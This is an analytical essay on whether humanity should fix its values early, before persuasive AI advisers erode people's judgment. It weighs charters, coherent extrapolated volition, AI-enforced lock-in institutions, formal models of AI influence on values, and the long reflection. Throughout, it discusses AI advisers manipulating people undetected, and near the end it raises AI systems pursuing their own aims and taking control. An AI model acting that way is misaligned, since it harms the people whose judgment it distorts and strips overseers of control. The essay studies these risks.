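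Both problems count against the premise that a commitment made now would hold and would be better than a later one (7). How serious the problems are depends on what the members decide to fix. They could fix moral rules that developers build into AI, a written charter that later people or AIs interpret, or a procedure for revising values. They could also fix a record of people as they are now, from which AI would work out what those people would want.

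| What the assembly fixes | What its members must agree on | Who else would have to agree | How someone could undo it | How later influence could enter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral rules built into AI | The rules and their exceptions | Every developer of powerful AI, or governments that can compel them | Retrain the AI, or build one without the rules | Through decisions about new cases |
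| A written charter | The wording, but not every application | The governments and companies it binds | Amend it, leave it or reinterpret it | Through the interpreters |
| A procedure for revising values | Who may make changes, and how | Everyone whose power it limits | Use it to abolish itself, or ignore it | Through the people who take part |
| A record of present people | Whom to record, and how to work out their wishes | The people recorded, and whoever runs the AI | Alter the record or the method | Through the choice of method |

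### Rules, charters and procedures

A narrow rule, such as a ban on AI that helps people commit torture, is the easiest of these to agree on quickly. But it binds only the systems that contain it, so if nine developers out of ten build it in, torturers will use the tenth developer's AI. Companies also replace their models often and could drop the rule each time. People would have to decide new cases, such as whether the ban protects a digital copy of someone's mind, and by then they might have had ten years of AI advice. Even with the rule in place, people could stop caring about torture, and then they might see no reason to keep the rule.

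A charter can cover far more, because people can agree on wording while disagreeing about what it implies. That makes a charter easier to adopt, but it also makes its meaning harder to keep fixed. In 1868 the United States added a clause to its constitution guaranteeing everyone the equal protection of the laws. In 1896 the Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation was compatible with the clause, and in 1954, with the wording unchanged, it ruled that segregated public schools were not.

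Most people today think the later judges were right. But a charter that allows judges to correct an old mistake also allows judges with compromised judgment to make a new one. An advocate could ask for more precise wording, but that would also preserve more of the drafters' mistakes.

A procedure for revising values fixes only how people may change the answers. Suppose the assembly has voted 110 to 90 to protect animals, and an AI adviser wants to reverse the decision. Under simple majority rule, the adviser has to persuade 11 of the 110 to switch. If a reversal needs two thirds of the 200 votes, the adviser has to persuade 44. The members could also require a second vote ten years later, so that a brief change of mind would not reverse the decision.

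These obstacles would slow honest changes of mind just as much. They also wouldn't stop an adviser that had already changed most members' values, since those members could follow the procedure perfectly and still get a corrupted result.

### The case against fixing today's moral opinions

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that no group, whether a company, a nation or all of humanity, should lock in its present morals. He expects that a small group may one day have to use powerful AI to stop others from destroying the world with it. He wants that group to remove the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth. He says an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future wouldn't work.

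His main example is ancient Rome. He thinks it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago, and he sees no reason to think a modern society would do better. This is persuasive for anyone who believes morals have improved since then. It has less force for someone who takes present values as the only standard, because Romans who judged the future by their own values might have seen the end of slavery as a loss, though few people today would want to live under the Romans' decision.

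Soares wants people to deal with the urgent danger first, then take their time over everything else through a healthy process. A better reply for the advocate of early commitment is that persuasive AI could keep influencing the people in that process after the danger of destruction had passed. Soares's plan needs some way to keep the process healthy, but his essay is mainly about AI that destroys the world.

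A commenter also objected, much as Carlsmith does, that no process is neutral. The commenter wrote that any choice of process "will bear the fingerprints of our own values", and thought this was fine. Another participant expected people to converge on important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and thought they could differ on matters like ice cream.

The commenter seems right that people who hand over the decision still influence it, but how much they influence it matters. If the Romans had made a procedure for public argument permanent, they would have left later generations much more freedom than if they had made slavery permanent.

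### Working out what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) contains the fullest proposal for using a record of present people. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

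Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to do the same for humanity. It would extrapolate people's wishes by working out what they would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would then act on the coherent wishes, meaning those that most people's extrapolated selves strongly shared.

Fred also wants to kill a man called Steve. He tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, the idea would horrify him, so the AI would not count his wish to kill Steve as part of his volition.

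The AI would also keep track of how reliable its conclusions were. Yudkowsky used three measures:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are.
- **Muddle** is how far they contradict each other.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now.

The AI would act less readily when these were high, especially if it was trying to make something happen rather than prevent it. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was supposed to stop in a way that everyone could see.

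Early commitment appeals to its advocates because later persuasion can't change an earlier record. If an AI adviser talks a member out of caring about animals in 2030, her record from 2026 will still show that she cared. The members may also find it easier to agree on a method than on its results. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, but both could accept an AI that worked out the figure from evidence. Agreement on a method is easier to reach while nobody knows what answer it will give.

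But nobody can record a whole mind today. The AI would have to infer people's values from letters, videos and surveys, and then make choices that those records don't settle. Arbital acknowledges that even terms such as "know more" are value-laden, since someone has to decide which facts the AI should tell the extrapolated Fred, and in what order. Carlsmith's doubts about ideal reflection apply here too, since different reasonable methods could produce different idealized versions of the same person.

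The result could also depend on whether the AI combines people's wishes before or after extrapolating them. In a discussion of *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a commenter suggested finding what humanity agrees on first and extrapolating afterwards. Suppose nearly everyone now feels mild concern for animals. If the AI combines their wishes first, it extrapolates from that shared concern. If it first extrapolates each person's wishes separately, half of the people might become strict vegetarians while the other half conclude that animals don't matter. The AI would then find no agreement and do nothing for animals.

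A model of a person might also fail to become wiser, however long the AI runs it. A program that predicts tomorrow's social media posts well could run for a thousand simulated years and just produce more posts of the same kind. *coherent extrapolated dreaming* objects more generally that Yudkowsky's proposal has no theory of what makes something able to become wise.

Persuasion could also distort the AI's prediction of what a member would think after hearing more arguments. To make that prediction, the AI has to choose arguments and show them to its model of her. If it searches for the ones that affect her most, it could manipulate the model just as an adviser might manipulate the real person. Her record would be unchanged, but the AI would act on the preferences it got from the manipulated model. A comment on Soares's essay warns about extrapolating people by exposing them to such extreme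 or highly optimised material.

The builders would influence the result if they kept adjusting the method until they liked its answers. Arbital recommends trying another method if the current one finds no agreement even on things like not wanting a paperclip-making AI to kill everyone. But it warns that after a dozen attempts, the builders would probably accept the first version whose remaining flaws they couldn't see. If they rejected every surprising answer, they would also end up with roughly the morals they started with.

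Even the rule for combining people's wishes can go badly wrong. One proposal has people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to make everyone else suffer, and that this suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and no future is worth 0, failing to agree is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, which is worse than no future. The 1 per cent could therefore demand almost everything in return for agreeing. A note added to Arbital in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this problem and accepts it as sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator.

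Yudkowsky didn't intend his method to be permanent. The AI could rewrite or replace it if people's extrapolated selves wanted that. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately after publishing it, and said that his essay had confused a process for getting started with a description of a good place to live. An assembly that adopted the method would fix a starting point without knowing the outcome.

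### How advanced AI could hold a commitment in place

Advanced AI might solve the problem of changing interpreters. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that such AI could keep an institution faithful to almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The three researchers make some large assumptions: that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, that somebody has solved alignment, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a single dominant institution and let it defend itself. They argue that all this is possible, but don't claim that anyone is likely to do it.

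Their argument has three parts: preserving information, executing intentions and preventing disruption.

An institution could preserve information about its founders' values by storing whole AI minds that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them, then consulting those minds whenever a new case came up. If brain emulation became possible, it could store the founders' own minds. Old texts, by contrast, leave most new questions unanswered. For example, nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they would have thought about a moral problem raised by new technology.

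Comparing digital copies can also correct errors. If three copies of a file each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at a given point, and the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, the figure falls to about 0.001 per cent. Keeping copies in many places would protect them from local disasters.

**Executing intentions.** The AI systems that do the institution's work need to learn about a changing world, and learning might change their values. The institution could therefore reset them often, test them in simulated crises and have less experienced copies supervise the others. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order and compare their conclusions. The institution would suspect that values had drifted if the conclusions depended on the order,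 or if a fresh copy was sure that an experienced one had broken a rule the fresh copy never wanted broken.

These tests have the same weakness as the filters Wei Dai and Paul Christiano discussed, because a fresh copy might also reject a good conclusion that it didn't yet understand. A cautious institution could respond by stopping philosophical inquiry altogether. Forethought points out that even incoherent values could then survive, since nobody would be allowed to discover the problem.

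**Preventing disruption.** An institution run by AI wouldn't depend on the loyalty of human soldiers or officials, and its leaders wouldn't die and leave successors with different views. It could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or forming a rival power.

It would also need to survive natural disasters. Humanity's risk of extinction or permanent collapse from natural causes is commonly estimated at 1 in 10,000 per century. If that stayed constant, the chance of surviving a million years would be 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. The three researchers think AI would be much more likely to survive, because diseases wouldn't affect it and it could use nuclear power if dust blocked out the sun. Their main exception is an encounter with a powerful alien civilisation.

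They consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, and are somewhat less sure of the one about executing intentions. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by letting nothing change. They put the chance that such stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20 per cent or more.

If they are right, a commitment could last a very long time, but this doesn't show that one made this year would. The members would vote before anyone had AI that could protect their decision. Their text would have to survive years of increasingly persuasive AI, and the people who eventually built the protective AI would have to interpret the text. As Forethought suggests, an institution could start with protections that should last a few decades and strengthen them later. But whoever strengthened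 the protections would have another chance to change the commitment itself.

The institution could also allow some change, blocking every route except those its founders approved of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That would suit Soares better than a fixed list of rules. But persuasive AI could still influence people through the approved routes.

### When the guardian also persuades

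An institution of this kind could keep its values in power even if no human still held them. Its AI would do the essential work, so the institution could let people believe what they liked. But its members probably also want people to go on caring about strangers, and an AI that keeps the rules in force wouldn't guarantee that.

The guardian might affect people's values anyway. If it also teaches children, gives advice and explains the rules, people will hear its moral outlook every day. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, models built on one moral theory moved people towards it, so this is a realistic concern. An AI whose moral views never changed might be a very effective persuader, because it would push people in the same direction for generations.

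Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, have modelled a related process. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, represent each person's values as a point in a space with many dimensions. Let *V* be that point, *M* the AI's picture of her values, and *E* the values that would work best in the society around her. At each step, her values and the AI's picture change by

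Δ*V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

Δ*M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*).

Here *α* is the strength of the AI's influence on her, *w* is how quickly she learns from society, and *λ* is how quickly the AI learns from her. The full model adds random exploration and a pull towards her friends' values. The researchers simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI.

The AI in the basic model has no values of its own to promote. It still holds people back, because its picture of them is always slightly out of date. If society changes by an amount *v* at every step, a person's values eventually trail behind by

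(*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*).

With the default settings (*α* = *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), a person would be 20 steps behind society without AI influence and 40 steps behind with it. If the AI learned a tenth as fast, she would be 220 steps behind.

Stronger AI influence also lengthens the delay after a sudden change. The researchers moved society's best values a long way at once and compared people under weak AI influence (*α* = 0.1) with people under strong influence (*α* = 0.5). The weakly influenced group soon recovered, but the strongly influenced group was still badly adapted when the simulation ended 120 steps later. People in the strongly influenced group kept using their AIs throughout because the AIs still agreed with them.

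In the basic model, what Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in is a long delay, because people eventually catch up if society doesn't change. The equations imply that once the slow part of the recovery begins, the remaining gap halves about every 30 steps under weak influence and about every 90 under strong influence.

That changes when the AI has fixed values. In an extension of the model, developers give every AI the same unchanging set of values *C*, which pulls on its picture of each user with strength *k*. If society stays the same and friends have no influence, a person's values settle at

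*V* = (*wE* + *bC*) / (*w* + *b*), where *b* = *αk* / (*λ* + *k*).

Suppose a member's own experience would lead her to rate the importance of animals at 80 out of 100, and the assembly has fixed the figure at 20. With the default settings and a *k* of 0.1, *b* is 0.05 and her rating ends up at 50. If the AI ignores her views completely (*λ* = 0), *b* rises to 0.1 and her rating ends up at 40. The pull continues indefinitely and affects everyone at once, so communities become more alike even if they never meet.

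These numbers only illustrate how the equations work. Nobody has measured *α* for moral values, and Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests it could be very small when an AI brings up a subject its user doesn't care to discuss. The model also leaves out the possibility that people might react against an AI that kept telling them what was right.

In the model, *E* is also the right direction for values to move in, so an AI that slows people down can only do harm. But advocates of early commitment fear that persuasive AI will push society somewhere worse, in which case the same slowness would protect people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the erosion of human rights as an example of a change that people might be better off resisting.

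As a remedy, they propose that the AI reduce its influence when a person's values have fallen behind *E*, and perhaps learn from her faster. To do this, the AI needs some way to recognise *E*. A manipulator who convinced the AI that society had moved on could make it stop resisting just when people needed it to resist.

The 90 members who voted against the commitment didn't accept the guardian's influence, and neither did anyone born later. A child whose AI tutor taught her the assembly's values would be in much the same position as one whose tutor taught her a sect's. The advocate might reply that the influence doesn't compromise anyone's judgment, because the members chose it. But that applies only to the 110 who voted for the commitment, who may be glad of a reminder of why they did.

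The members could try to separate the two jobs by having one AI enforce a few rules and never discuss ethics. This would work best for rules like the ban on torture, which an AI can enforce without advising anyone. But people would still want moral advice and would get it from other AIs, so their values could drift away from the rules. After a few generations, the first AI might be enforcing rules that almost nobody believed in. It would then have to keep enforcing them against people's wishes, persuade people to accept them again, or let people change them.

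## When is it better to commit early than to wait?

The members should commit this year if waiting longer would probably make their decision worse. Waiting gives them time to learn, but it also gives AI more chances to compromise their judgment unnoticed. A simple model can be used to compare the benefit of learning with this risk, although nobody has measured its inputs. Much of the appeal of committing early comes from older cases in which people restrict their own future choices, but humanity's situation differs from those cases in several ways.

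### Ulysses and the young Russian

Precommitment means restricting one's later choices because one expects to make them badly. In the best-known example, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that he will sail past the Sirens, whose songs lure sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders not to free him however much he begs.

Ulysses wants to go to the Sirens only while he can hear them, but in a case invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's values change for good. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) retells and criticises the case. A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only if his wife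 agrees, and he makes her promise to refuse. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard him as gone and her husband as his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document, and she refuses.

Parfit thinks she does the right thing. His case and the story of Ulysses are persuasive for similar reasons. In each, a man has some idea of what will happen to him, has a clear preference beforehand, and mainly restricts himself. Ulysses can even expect to approve of the restriction later. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster quotes Spinoza's remark that Ulysses thanked his comrades afterwards.

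Humanity knows much less about its danger than Ulysses did about his. Circe told him what the Sirens' song would do and where he would hear it. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. One answer is that the earlier Ulysses predicted what the later one would demand, and why, so they learn nothing new from his begging. The members have nobody to give them such a specific warning. In ten years they might ask to undo their vote because they have come to think that animals matter more than they used to believe. Whoever enforces the commitment couldn't tell from the request alone whether an AI had manipulated them or they had learned something.

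The Sirens also stay on their island, so the crew can untie Ulysses once the ship has passed. He gives up his freedom for an hour or so and never commits to a destination. His example therefore supports avoiding AI advisers during a dangerous period more than it supports settling humanity's values before that period begins.

The Russian's commitment is permanent, which makes it a closer comparison. But readers may sympathise with him mainly because they like his ideals. A different young landowner might despise the peasants and worry that age will soften him. He might sign a document that forbids him ever to give them land, and make his wife promise to hold him to it. He would foresee the change just as well, and his preference would be just as clear, but most people would probably want his wife to release him from it. If so, a clear earlier preference isn't enough. The earlier values also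 have to be good enough to deserve protection, which is again the premise about present judgment (1).

Beck objects that the young Russian isn't binding himself. On Parfit's view, someone whose character changes enough is in some ways a different self, and a promise binds only the self that makes it. The middle-aged man can't release his wife because she made her promise to a self who no longer exists. But by the same reasoning, the young man had no right to give away land that the middle-aged man would inherit, because people can't bind others by their own promises.

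Beck also points out that the wife would change over twenty years. If she has become a different self, the promise no longer binds her. If the changes are only partial, she keeps some of her obligation, but her husband also keeps some of his right to release her, because he has lost his socialism but has not lost all his memories, projects and traits of character.

An early commitment has the same problems on a larger scale. The members would be making choices that belong to other people, many of whom aren't born yet. And like the wife, whoever guards the commitment could change while guarding it.

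### Elster's doubts about societies that bind themselves

Spinoza thought that kings could follow Ulysses' example by telling their judges to disregard any royal command that broke the established laws. Many later writers have likewise described constitutions as a society's protection against its own bad decisions. Elster once partly agreed, suggesting in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) that people could see independent central banks and regular elections as forms of self-binding.

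Elster later changed his mind. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits the change to a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip that people in politics try "only to bind others", never themselves. Elster thinks this goes too far but is closer to the truth than his earlier view. He adds that Ulysses, besides binding himself, put wax in the rowers' ears.

In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster gives an example from the French Revolution. In 1789, Louis XVI threatened the constituent assembly by gathering troops around Versailles, where it was meeting. The constitution of 1791 then forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The assembly imposed this rule on the king, who had no say in it.

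Elster also imagines a group of constitution-makers, 51 per cent of whom favour strong property rights but expect to become a minority. They can write those rights into the constitution and require a 67 per cent majority to remove them. The assembly's majority of 110 could similarly require two thirds of the 200 votes for any later change, which would let 67 members block a reversal that the other 133 wanted. Nobody could tell from the text of the commitment whether the majority sincerely feared AI persuasion or simply feared losing the argument.

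Some societies bind themselves. Elster gives the example of the Hungarian assembly that in 1989 and 1990 created a powerful constitutional court, which could strike down parliament's own laws. But constitutions usually make change difficult, not impossible, and people can always act outside them. A person can hand control to someone else, and a country can sometimes hand it to an international body such as the International Monetary Fund, but humanity has nobody outside it to hold it to its commitments. An AI guardian might come closest, though people would first have to build it and agree on its instructions.

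Binding people too tightly can also provoke them. Elster cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft a French constitution in 1848 and concluded that making orderly change easy was safer than trying to make a form of government permanent. Otherwise, people who wanted change might see revolt as the only way to get it.

None of this shows that an early commitment would do harm. Elster distinguishes why people adopt a rule from whether it has good effects, and a majority with selfish motives could still pass a rule that protects everyone from manipulation. But the advocate has to justify the commitment to the 90 members who voted against it and to later generations, and she can't do that just by saying that people may tie their own hands. Holmes (1988) raises this difficulty about constitutions in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, where he asks how the consent of the governed can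 fit with a convention that pre-empts their later consent.

### A model of when to vote

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose the members can vote at any time, and that what they decide then lasts. Let *V*(*t*) be the value of the commitment they would make after *t* years if their judgment were still sound, and *W* the value of the one they would make if AI had compromised it. Let *h* again be the yearly hazard rate, this time for a compromise that nobody detects. The chance that the members' judgment is still sound after *t* years is then *e*^(−*ht*), so the expected value of voting at that point is

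*e*^(−*ht*)*V*(*t*) + (1 − *e*^(−*ht*))*W*.

Waiting a little longer improves a sound commitment at the rate *V*′(*t*). It also risks a loss of *V*(*t*) − *W* at the rate *h*. If learning slows down over time, the members should wait as long as the gain is larger than the risk, and vote when

*V*′(*t*) = *h*(*V*(*t*) − *W*).

To calculate dates, suppose that *V*(*t*) = 100 − 40*e*^(−0.1*t*) and *W* = 30. A sound commitment is then worth 60 points this year and about 85 in ten years, and its value slowly approaches 100. At the start, learning adds 4 points a year and a compromise would lose the members 30 points, so they should vote at once if *h* is at least 4/30, or about 0.133. Otherwise they should wait, as the table shows. Voting this year is worth 60 points in every row.

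| Yearly hazard (*h*) | Best wait | Value of voting at the best time | Value of voting in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 18.4 years | 83 | 80 |
| 0.02 | 12.3 years | 76 | 75 |
| 0.05 | 5.4 years | 66 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 years | 61 | 50 |
| 0.2 | None | 60 | 37 |

If the members can vote only now or in ten years, they should wait when *h* is below about 0.06. At that rate, AI would have a 46 per cent chance of compromising the assembly before the later vote. So waiting can be right even when it is quite dangerous, if people have a lot to learn.

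Voting too early can be as bad as waiting too long. If *h* is 0.01, voting this year loses 23 points compared with voting at the best time. If *h* is 0.2, waiting ten years also loses about 23 points. Anyone who argues for either choice on grounds of caution is therefore assuming they know which one is safer.

Better detection makes waiting more attractive. Suppose *h* is 0.2, but outside checks catch half of all compromises and the assembly repairs those at once. The hazard of an undetected compromise falls to 0.1, and the best choice changes from voting now to waiting about 1.3 years. The gain is less than a point, though, so a check that works only half the time doesn't make a long wait sensible.

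The members should also be more willing to wait if the damage would partly heal. Raising *W* from 30 to 50 reduces the initial loss caused by a compromise from 30 points to 10 and raises the threshold for voting at once from 0.133 to 0.4. Someone who sees no value in a future with compromised values would set *W* at zero, which lowers the threshold to about 0.067. The German surveys give some reason to expect partial recovery, but only from influences that ended.

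If the members have nothing left to learn, *V*′(*t*) is zero and any hazard is a reason to vote now, as long as a sound commitment is worth more than a compromised one. People who feel sure of their values will find this version of the argument convincing, but earlier generations also felt sure of theirs.

### The value of keeping the choice open

So far the members have had to choose a date without learning anything about the danger itself. In reality, they could get a better estimate of *h* from trials that compare people who take AI advice with people who don't. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value, and here it can be large.

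Suppose the members think *h* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.2. If they have to fix a date today, their best choice is to vote in about two years, with an expected value of just under 61 points, barely better than voting now. But suppose they could learn the true hazard from a two-year trial. If it is 0.2, they vote straight after the trial and get about 55 points, 5 fewer than if they had voted at the start. If it is 0.01, they wait another sixteen years and get 83. The average is 69 points, so being able to act on the trial's result adds about 8 points.

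With these numbers, the trial is worth running unless the members are more than about 82 per cent sure that the hazard is the high one. This is a strong argument against voting immediately on present evidence, which mostly covers opinions about policy and moral answers over a couple of weeks. The argument depends on the trial giving the right answer and on the members still being able to agree quickly once they have the results. If agreement took thirty years, they would need to start drafting long before the trial ended.

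Option value also depends on whether the people choosing later will still be able to judge well. Waiting to vote until members' judgment is compromised is no better than voting too early. Anyone who gives the usual advice to keep options open therefore also has to explain how people will protect their judgment in the meantime.

### What the model leaves out

The hazard probably won't be constant. If it is zero today and rises by 0.02 every year, the best wait is about 3.4 years, even though the hazard passes 0.133 before the end of the seventh year. A large future danger is therefore a reason to vote before it arrives, but not necessarily today.

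Learning may not slow down steadily either. Wei Dai thinks that later years of extra time before advanced AI could be worth more than earlier ones, partly because humanity may have to solve several problems. To adapt one of his examples, suppose that success requires solving four independent problems. Each has a 50 per cent chance of being solved already, and the chance that it remains unsolved halves every ten years. The chance that all four are solved is 6 per cent today, 32 per cent after ten years and 59 per cent after twenty, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Dai also expects progress to jump if people find ways to increase human intelligence. Others reply that the first months of extra time are the most valuable, because they keep people from being taken by surprise.

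If Dai is right, comparing a year's learning with a year's risk can mislead the members. Suppose a sound commitment is worth 60 points if made in the next fifteen years, and 100 points if made after that, once somebody has solved the last problem. Waiting one year gains nothing, so the one-year comparison favours voting now. Yet at a hazard of 0.02, waiting the full fifteen years is worth about 82 points rather than 60. The members would have to compare whole plans instead of looking one year ahead.

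The effect of doubt about the members' present judgment depends on the kind of doubt. If AI may already have compromised the members and nobody will ever find out, voting is worth less at every date, but the best date stays the same. If outsiders could find and repair the damage given time, the possibility of compromise is a reason to wait. Ordinary human error, which existed long before AI, is also a reason to wait. If the members' present values made a sound commitment this year worth only 40 points instead of 60, and its value still approached 100 at the same relative pace, the threshold for voting at once would rise from 0.133 to 0.6.

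The commitment also might not last. If a text the members agreed on this year had only an even chance of lasting, and a failed commitment was as bad as a compromised one, voting now would be worth 45 points instead of 60. Waiting for better ways to protect the decision might then be better, even if the members learned nothing about ethics in the meantime.

The hardest omission to resolve is the standard for measuring *V*. A commitment's worth depends on whether we judge it by moral truth, by people's present values, or by what they would value after reflection. If present values are the only standard, *V* can rise only as people learn more facts or find better ways to get what they already want, so the case for voting soon is stronger. If we use the values people would hold after reflection, *V* may rise for centuries. People who agree on every fact about AI persuasion could therefore choose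 dates a hundred years apart because they use different standards.

### The case for a long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks humanity should do as much moral thinking as possible before anything becomes irreversible. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that the values people adopt over the next few centuries could shape the whole future, because advanced AI could let a ruling group preserve its values indefinitely. Advocates of early commitment share that fear, but MacAskill concludes that people should keep their options open. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this part of the book at length and then criticises it in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022).

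MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good life and a good society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before locking in values or settling other stars. In its research agenda, the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, has suggested tens of thousands of years (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

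The argument for waiting is that people should have little confidence in today's values and that a lot is at stake. If humanity could last for millions of years, a delay of a thousand years uses up a tiny share of the future, while fixing the wrong values could spoil nearly all of it. MacAskill doesn't trust ordinary competition between cultures to lead to the right values, because a culture can spread by conquest, immigration or having more children, and none of these makes it morally better. He would rather rely on reason, reflection and empathy, and on people using them to persuade each other.

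MacAskill would commit early to protecting the conditions for moral argument while leaving its conclusions open. He accepts what he calls the lock-in paradox, that people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He favours free speech, political experiments, and rules that stop any one country from becoming too populous.

Hanson thinks the protection could cause the problem it is meant to prevent. An authority strong enough to limit competition between nations for centuries would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under competition. He also doubts that deliberation has changed values much in the past, so he doubts that it will in future.

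Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, had already argued that a long reflection requires something close to a world government. Many people's small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing all such changes would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. People who lived for centuries in an unchanging world of moral debate might also come to regard that world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Hanson quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who asks why people who could carry on a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

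Toby Ord, a philosopher who also supports a long reflection, anticipated part of this worry. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord warns that a single world state could lock in bad values, and says he would prefer the fewest international rules that would keep one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson replies that such rules might stop a few specific disasters but couldn't hold back irreversible change in general. This objection seems right if the reflection has to preserve nearly every option, but it is less damaging if people only need to avoid a few especially final choices, such as giving an AI permanent authority over everyone.

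*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress. In the model, *V* might stop rising because the protection had removed whatever made people learn.

A very long reflection also requires an extremely low yearly chance that people's judgment is compromised without anyone noticing. For people to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping sound judgment for 10,000 years, that yearly chance has to be about one in 95,000. For ten years, it has to be about one in a hundred. The ten-year target may be achievable, but nobody knows how to meet the 10,000-year one. The yearly chance would also have to include the risk that the authority protecting people starts manipulating them.

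Part of the disagreement may be about values, not predictions. The reply *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suggests that Hanson might accept that a long reflection would make the future better by present standards, but not care strongly about meeting them. If so, the two sides disagree about what *V* measures. Hanson's warning about central power doesn't depend on this, because someone who cares a great deal about present values also has reason to fear an authority that could replace those values.

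Hanson's criticism isn't much help to advocates of early commitment, because their plan also needs a strong authority. Whoever enforces a permanent set of values has to control everyone who prefers different ones, and for longer than MacAskill's reflection would last. Hanson does allow that people might slow change in a few limited areas for a limited time, to think harder about especially important choices. Ten years without a vote on humanity's values would be that kind of delay.

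### Postponing the moral questions

Paul Christiano proposes a third option besides voting now and reflecting for centuries, which is to put off moral deliberation until people can protect it. He divides what people do into deliberation (such as learning, resolving disagreements and thinking about what they want) and competition (such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars). Competition pushes people towards whichever ideas spread best, so he wants to keep it from determining what they end up valuing.

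People could stop competing until everyone had finished thinking, but that would mean halting any economic growth that could give one side an advantage. Christiano thinks it more realistic to let AI systems compete on people's behalf. The systems would earn money, protect their owners and keep them away from the worst of the competition. Years later, when people had a clearer idea of what they wanted, they could tell the systems how to use whatever the systems had gained. Christiano imagines many people living recognisably human lives in the meantime, with moral change coming through conversation and over generations.

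This resembles Ulysses' plan more than an early vote does, because people would accept restrictions during a dangerous period and get their freedom back afterwards. But it requires AI systems that faithfully serve their owners. If those systems had aims of their own, people could find after the waiting period that they no longer controlled anything.

The model can include postponement. Suppose the hazard of moral deliberation with today's AI advisers is 0.2, high enough that voting now is better than deliberating. Suppose also that the members can stop deliberating for ten years, during which *V* stays at 60, and then resume with protections that cut the hazard to 0.01. If the hazard during the ten years is also 0.01, this plan is worth about 78 points, far more than voting now. If it is 0.05, the plan is worth 62 points, and above about 0.057 it is worse than voting now. Whether postponement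 is better therefore depends on whether putting off moral questions keeps people safe, and on whether the protections ever arrive.

Christiano has doubts about the first of these. People may keep arguing about morality online, and may tell their AIs not to shield them from what they read. In his discussion with Dai, he worried more about this than about whether communities could trust each other again. The members could agree not to debate animals for ten years, but their AI tutors, news and friends would still affect how they felt about animals.

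Persuasion also causes trouble later, because people need to hear each other's arguments to deliberate well, but every conversation is a chance to manipulate someone. Christiano has no complete solution. Groups could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, then reunite. But by then some might have become hostile, and others might have reached real insights that outsiders wouldn't dare listen to. Groups could also agree early on not to manipulate each other or race to become smarter first, though someone would have to notice when a group broke the agreement.

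Christiano admits that removing competition would weaken a check on bad reasoning. Today, communities that reason badly tend to lose influence to communities that see the world more accurately. If AI protected everyone's share of the future regardless of how well they thought, a community could reach absurd conclusions and still have enormous resources to spend on them. On balance, Christiano still favours separating deliberation from competition, but he would like to keep some mild forms of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

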